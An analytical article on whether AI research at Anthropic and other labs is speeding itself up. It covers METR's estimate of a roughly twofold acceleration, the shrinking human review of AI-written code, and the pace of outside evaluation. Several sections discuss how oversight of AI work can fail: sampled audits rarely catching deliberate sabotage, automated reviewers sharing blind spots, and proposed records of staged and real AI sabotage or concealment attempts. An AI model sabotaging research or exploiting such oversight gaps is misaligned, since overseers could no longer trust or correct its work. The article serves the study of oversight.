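Studies of public software projects have found similar patterns. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted requests from contributors who did not own the relevant code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, and far fewer comments per line still for accounts that run fleets of agents.

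They also quote staff at AI companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, put the company on the third of his "steps of AI adoption", where people step into the development process only in exceptional cases. These are individual remarks, but they make it less likely that a person carefully reads most AI-written code at either company.

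Anthropic contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, says this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive if each line is as useful as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

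The eightfold rise in code also suggests that review and other work did not have to keep pace with coding, or that much of the extra code was less useful. A reader's comment on Kwa's note describes a case in which coding was half the job and the other half had to grow in step with it. In that case, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Slow review may explain part of the gap, but so may testing, planning, or code that nobody needed.

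### Outside evaluation takes longer

Outside reviews usually take weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ran for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and that METR published the results on 5 November. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August–September and another in September–October, so at least one new model, and probably two, was finished during the assessment. METR saw data on unreleased models, which made its findings less out of date than they would otherwise have been.

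Other reviews took about as long. METR (2026) published its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's own report on frontier risks in February and March came out on 19 May, according to its *Featured Research* list. Anthropic had released another risk report by the end of August. METR later found that the public version understated how much progress was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

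None of this had to slow Anthropic down, because it could keep training while METR worked. But if each model had to pass an 11-week assessment before work on the next could begin, a company could train fewer than five models a year, even if training took no time. Anthropic completed three runs between July and October, a rate of about nine a year. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would be about long enough for one assessment like METR's.

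### What embedded evaluators could change

In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Such evaluators could begin checking a model while it was still in training. If they finished at about the same time as the training run, their work would add almost no time to the round.

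Better access could also make each assessment shorter. METR described the information it received as "relatively narrow", and Anthropic declined a few of its data requests. METR's view of what might hold back progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR probably spent some of the 11 weeks working out what to ask for, which a permanent team would need to do less often.

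By early November, the promise had produced little that outsiders could check. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote then that METR's assessment had begun well before the commitment and was separate from it. He called the assessment a good example of why evaluators are useful, but did not name the embedded evaluators or report any findings from them. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks.

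Evaluators with access inside a company may still be unable to tell the public what they see. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Access by itself also doesn't let evaluators stop a training run. If they can only advise, their work may not slow the company at all, however long it takes.

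### Reading less, or reading later

A company that wants to keep people involved without such long waits can have them check a sample of the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it. As in the oral defence of a thesis, the researchers have to explain the work without help from AI. They need a thorough understanding of its design and a good grasp of the results, but don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. If they fail, they must pause that work and any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its permission to release anything.

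Sampling is good at finding widespread problems. If researchers don't understand 10% of their projects, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one of these. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if they know they might have to explain their work. But if one project in a thousand contains deliberate sabotage, 20 random audits have only a 2% chance of including one.

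Automated reviewers can read everything quickly. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to ask one copy of Astra to read another's output. But both copies may miss the same faults. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%, but if they always miss the same faults, they still miss 20%. Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which suggests that it is useful but far from complete.

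A company can also use automated reviewers to decide which changes people should read. If the automated reviewers forward one change in five, people who can read 100 a day can handle 500. If agents then produce ten times as many, the automated reviewers can forward only one in 50. People can keep up with growing output only if they read an ever smaller share of it, so the review depends more and more on which changes the automated reviewers choose.

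Another option is to review work only at set points, such as before a large training run. Agents can then work without interruption for most of the round, and reviewers can concentrate on the decisions that matter most. But faults stay hidden for longer. On average, it takes about three and a half days before anyone looks for a fault with weekly reviews, and about six and a half weeks with quarterly reviews, by which time agents may have built a lot on top of it. Reviewers also have more to read at once, and may be tempted to skim.

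### When does review save time?

Review saves the most repair time when it keeps a flaw out of a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues note that the developer would otherwise have to retrain the model, and that some flaws may never be discovered.

A five-day review before a 90-day training run saves time on average if it catches every flaw that would ruin the run and more than 5.6% of runs have such a flaw. If it catches only half of these flaws, the threshold is 11%. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its environments when it checked them in April, though a problem in one environment doesn't necessarily ruin a run.

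By contrast, a two-day review of a one-day experiment can never save time if a failed experiment wastes only the day it took. The review might still be worthwhile if a wrong result could mislead researchers for months.

Review saves less time as AI speeds up the rest of the round. With a nine-day training run instead of a 90-day one, the five-day review would save time only if more than 56% of runs had a fatal flaw. Below that rate, a company that cared only about speed would drop the review, even if the flaws it caught had become more dangerous.

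Reviewers may also get worse at finding mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Reviewers who have stopped writing code themselves might need longer to reach the same confidence.

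### What could a company measure?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, distinguish how much oversight AI research needs from how much it gets, and call the difference the "oversight gap". Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving researchers more time and better tools for checking. A company may also have enough reviewers and still not use them, for instance to save money. The measures they propose include these:

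| Measure | What the company would record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its oversight systems catch | Tests may be unrealistic and don't show how often AI attempts sabotage unprompted |
| Defects by level of review | Faults in AI-produced work, how serious they are and how long they took to find | People may disagree about what counts as a fault |
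| Researchers' time | Hours spent directing AI and reviewing its output | Tracking raises privacy concerns, and time spent is a poor guide to quality |
| Major decisions | How AI influenced choices such as launching a training run, and who oversaw it | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Permissions | Which actions AI may take with or without human approval | Someone has to collect the rules from every team and keep them current |
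| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Some attempts may go unnoticed |

They think the records of time, decisions and permissions are the most feasible places to start. Tracking defects would take the most effort, partly because people and AI often write different parts of the same work, but it would come closest to showing whether review is worth the time. If work that people had read carefully had no fewer serious faults than work that only a program had read, the company could cut review to save time without losing much. If it had far fewer, the harm from cutting review would outweigh the time saved.

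Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures often come too late to prevent damage, and that nobody has said what value should make a company stop. Their audits are meant to supply that rule, since a failed audit halts the work. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet shown how often real teams would fail, so it is hard to estimate how much the audits would slow the work.

None of the measures in the table records how long work waits for review. A company could easily measure this, but the figure would be misleading by itself. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest pull requests took less time overall in 2026 than at the 2025 peak, because more of them skipped careful review. A regulator would also need to know how much of the work people had read.

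## Is anything slowing self-improvement at AI companies now?

Outsiders rarely see how fast a company's research is moving, let alone what is slowing it. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

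Anthropic's progress sped up a great deal in a year when the company also had failures, reviews and pauses. It might have sped up even more without them.

### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR the test scores of unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, and figures for computing power, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though some sensitive topics were off limits. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's description of this access at length.

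METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic decided which non-public information to remove. METR could still disclose that something was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasons for thinking that AI caused the speed-up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though METR says much of the material has several plausible interpretations, so even readers who saw all of it might disagree.

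Future assessments may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, under a separate arrangement from October, six METR employees have office space at Anthropic and access to its internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

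### How METR measured the speed-up

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical method places models and benchmarks on one scale, so Anthropic can score a model it has run on only some of the benchmarks. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

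Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting a line in two pieces to the scores over time and comparing the slopes. METR estimates that the slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An index that had risen by 10 points a year before that date and by 19 points a year since would give the same ratio. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer statement that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

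The result does not seem to depend much on the method. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports that METR tried other statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and that almost every version gave a result of around two.

A single increase in a trend line's slope is not evidence that the slope will keep increasing. In the growth equation, an r above 1 would make the slope rise continually, whereas a two-piece fit assumes that the slope changed once and then stayed constant. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, and it could not rule out much faster progress within six months. But a year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to distinguish a single speed-up from the start of a continuing one.

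### Could the estimate be wrong?

Rodriguez considers Ord's objection the strongest. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. With an allowance for such a jump, the line becomes only about 1.4 times as steep.

thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change. The three unreleased models make this harder to argue, because they continued the steeper trend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. Ord's objection therefore weakens the public case more than it weakens METR's own, which nobody outside the two organisations can assess.

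METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too high. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or to the index's focus on tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example above had been 12 points a year rather than 10, the speed-up would be 1.6 rather than 1.9.

The estimate could also be too low, since the index has sometimes understated how much models' practical abilities were growing. For instance, mathematics scores have not been rising much faster than before, according to Rodriguez, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

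Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

### How much of it is due to AI?

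METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but says this number is very uncertain. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR does not think they can explain why it has lasted.

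The timing fits, since the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. One staff member also said that some promising ideas emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Neither observation is strong evidence, and the evidence behind the 80% is mostly hidden. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon contribute more by itself.

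Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double their estimate from a few months earlier. The answers came from informal polls, and METR gave them very little weight. In May, METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

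A twelvefold gain for individuals could still be consistent with a twofold gain for the company, as Cotra (2026) shows arithmetically in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

AI capability grows through more computing power for training and better algorithms. If each contributed half of past growth and only algorithmic progress sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Cotra puts the necessary increase at two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. But finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress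 also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold increase in labour.

The reasoning depends on a simple assumption about how labour and experiments combine, and other assumptions would give quite different numbers. Kwa estimated from the volume of merged code that researchers had become more than twice as productive, which is compatible with Cotra's estimate but much less specific.

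### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's published estimates are mostly lower than METR's, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report, via Benzinga (2026) | Less than 2 | Research with AI compared with research without it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, via thezvi | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate in September |
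| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, via Infobae | 1.7 | Growth of capabilities, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, from the index | 1.9 | Growth since October 2025 compared with growth before |
| METR, overall | About 2 | All the evidence, including what Anthropic removed |
| Ord, via Rodriguez | 1.4 | The same index, allowing for a one-off jump at Mythos |

Unreleased models explain the gap between 1.7 and 1.9. The August figure compares Anthropic's speed with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compares it with its past speed, so both organisations could be right. For example, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be making progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

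But that does not settle the disagreement about August. When METR used Anthropic's private numbers, it got a speed-up of 1.97, just below the twofold line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had become less confident by August because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

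The company's automation index measures the role AI plays in each piece of research. The share of research that Claude led, with people still supervising, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam, a futurist and novelist, points out that although Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, the index recorded no cases in which it completed research tasks autonomously. The 26% does not contradict METR's 80%, because AI can speed up a project without leading it.

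The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

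Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in the latest version of the filing, the company says it has met the threshold, but adds only that it is evaluating the implications. The report that McCandlish promised is supposed to set out Anthropic's position on the policy, along with new safety and security measures. Those measures might slow research more than the present ones, especially if the company had to finish them before training another model.

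### Will the feedback sustain itself?

Naam accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. As an illustration, if Burtsev's reproduction number were 0.1 to 0.2, ten improvements would lead to one or two more, and those to fewer still, so the total would level off somewhere between 11 and 12.5. Cunningham and colleagues also found the feedback too weak, but by their rough numbers, doubling its strength would be more than enough.

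METR's result does not refute either estimate. It concerns how much faster research has become, while Naam asks whether the next gain will be large enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. AI could double the pace of research and then fail to increase it any further.

Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of real research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time took people about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on tasks that take people about three hours. Extrapolating from Epoch's index would give about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times OpenAI's figure.

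Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ. The lack of improvement is also hard to interpret, because staff may give better models harder work even when the estimated time stays the same. But the gap is large enough to be a good reason not to use benchmark results to forecast what agents can do unaided in a laboratory.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, expects AI to become central to building AI. But he thinks friction will grow as companies add computing power and agents, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

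One thing slowing self-improvement is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while good researchers have to make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that people were excited during his doctorate about software that would design AI models automatically, but that it never changed his job.

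Another constraint is that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, let alone 300. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to run into the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He also expects people to keep control of the largest budgets. Companies already let agents run experiments that cost less than $1 million a day, but he doubts they would hand over billions of dollars of computing power without supervision.

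METR's assessment counts against a strong version of this view, since Anthropic's progress has sped up despite friction. But Lambert's main worry is about work with no single measure of success, which Anthropic's index covers least well.

A small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), tested such work more directly. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly.

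The questions were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. But the study covers only two cases, so it can show that agents sometimes fail at open-ended research, but not how often. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach. Agents that would fail if left alone could still help a company a great deal if its researchers correct them along the way.

### Computing power, data and judgement

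METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view kept changing. The finding does not cover delays from downtime, lost context or human review, which could slow a company even if it had enough chips and data.

Downtime is probably the least important of these for now. It has the same effect as a cut in computing power, which has been growing fast. At a company whose computing power triples every year, 24 days of growth make up for a permanent loss of 7% of it, about the share of training time that Google lost with Gemini 2.5. Growth could slow if money ran short, but leading AI companies can spend much of their revenue on chips. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their combined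 revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026.

Lost context and slow review mainly reduce the amount of useful research labour. In Cotra's simple model, losing a fifth of that labour would slow algorithmic progress by about 11%. If algorithms once contributed half of the growth in capability, and their contribution has since tripled while the rest stayed constant, they now account for three-quarters of it, and overall progress would slow by about 8%. Losing a fifth of the computing power for experiments would have the same effect. The model leaves out the delays that can arise when a person must approve every important step, even if plenty of labour is available.

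Whether data will run short depends largely on the kind of work. Naam notes that today's models need far more training data than people do. But in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, a machine can generate as many examples as needed and check them almost perfectly. One reader of Lambert's essay said this refutes his whole argument, because models will soon produce all the useful data they need, first in mathematics, then in programming and probably physics.

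That would follow only if practice on problems with checkable answers also made models better at choosing experiments or judging unclear results. Lambert doubts that it will carry over so easily. If it doesn't, companies will need people to write and grade examples of research, and a shortage of human time will limit the supply of data. Review can limit even the supply of machine-produced data, as Anthropic found before its April freeze on training environments.

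Delays caused by an agent's poor research judgement are also hard to separate from delays caused by slow human review. A better model would stop less often to ask what to do next, but it would wait just as long when company rules require a person to approve the next step. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures on how often people step in or supervise do not separate these two cases, so they can't show how much time better models or fewer rules would each save.

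### What can a fast year with pauses show?

Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed during a year that included the April freeze and the summer's pauses, so such pauses are compatible with fast progress. How much they slowed it is unknown, because nobody could observe the same year without them.

The pauses and other delays could have slowed Anthropic substantially without the effect being visible in METR's estimate. If they set progress back five weeks, Anthropic's speed-up would have been 2.1 without them, instead of 1.9. If they set it back three months, the speed-up would have been 2.5, which is still inside METR's 95% interval. The pauses might also have sped up progress overall by removing faulty training tasks.

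Constraints that slowed progress in both periods, such as equipment failures, are even harder to detect because they leave the ratio unchanged.

Comparing companies would not help much either. OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, but the two also differ in computing power, staff and methods. According to Freedom Bunker, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", but such signs don't measure the rate of improvement.

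Anthropic's longest training delay, from November to January, came too late to affect METR's figures. It will also be hard to establish how much time was lost. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The post's author believes that some delay occurred, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk, but the company controls the evidence of how long it was.

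The author also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November. But releases don't reliably show how fast research is moving. For example, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, according to Amodei.

Evaluators inside Anthropic could learn more from future pauses if the company recorded a forecast of model scores and a planned training date before each one, so that they could compare both with what happened. Anthropic already makes such forecasts and showed METR some of them. A single missed forecast might have other causes, but a series of them, from both paused and unpaused projects, would begin to show how much time the pauses took.
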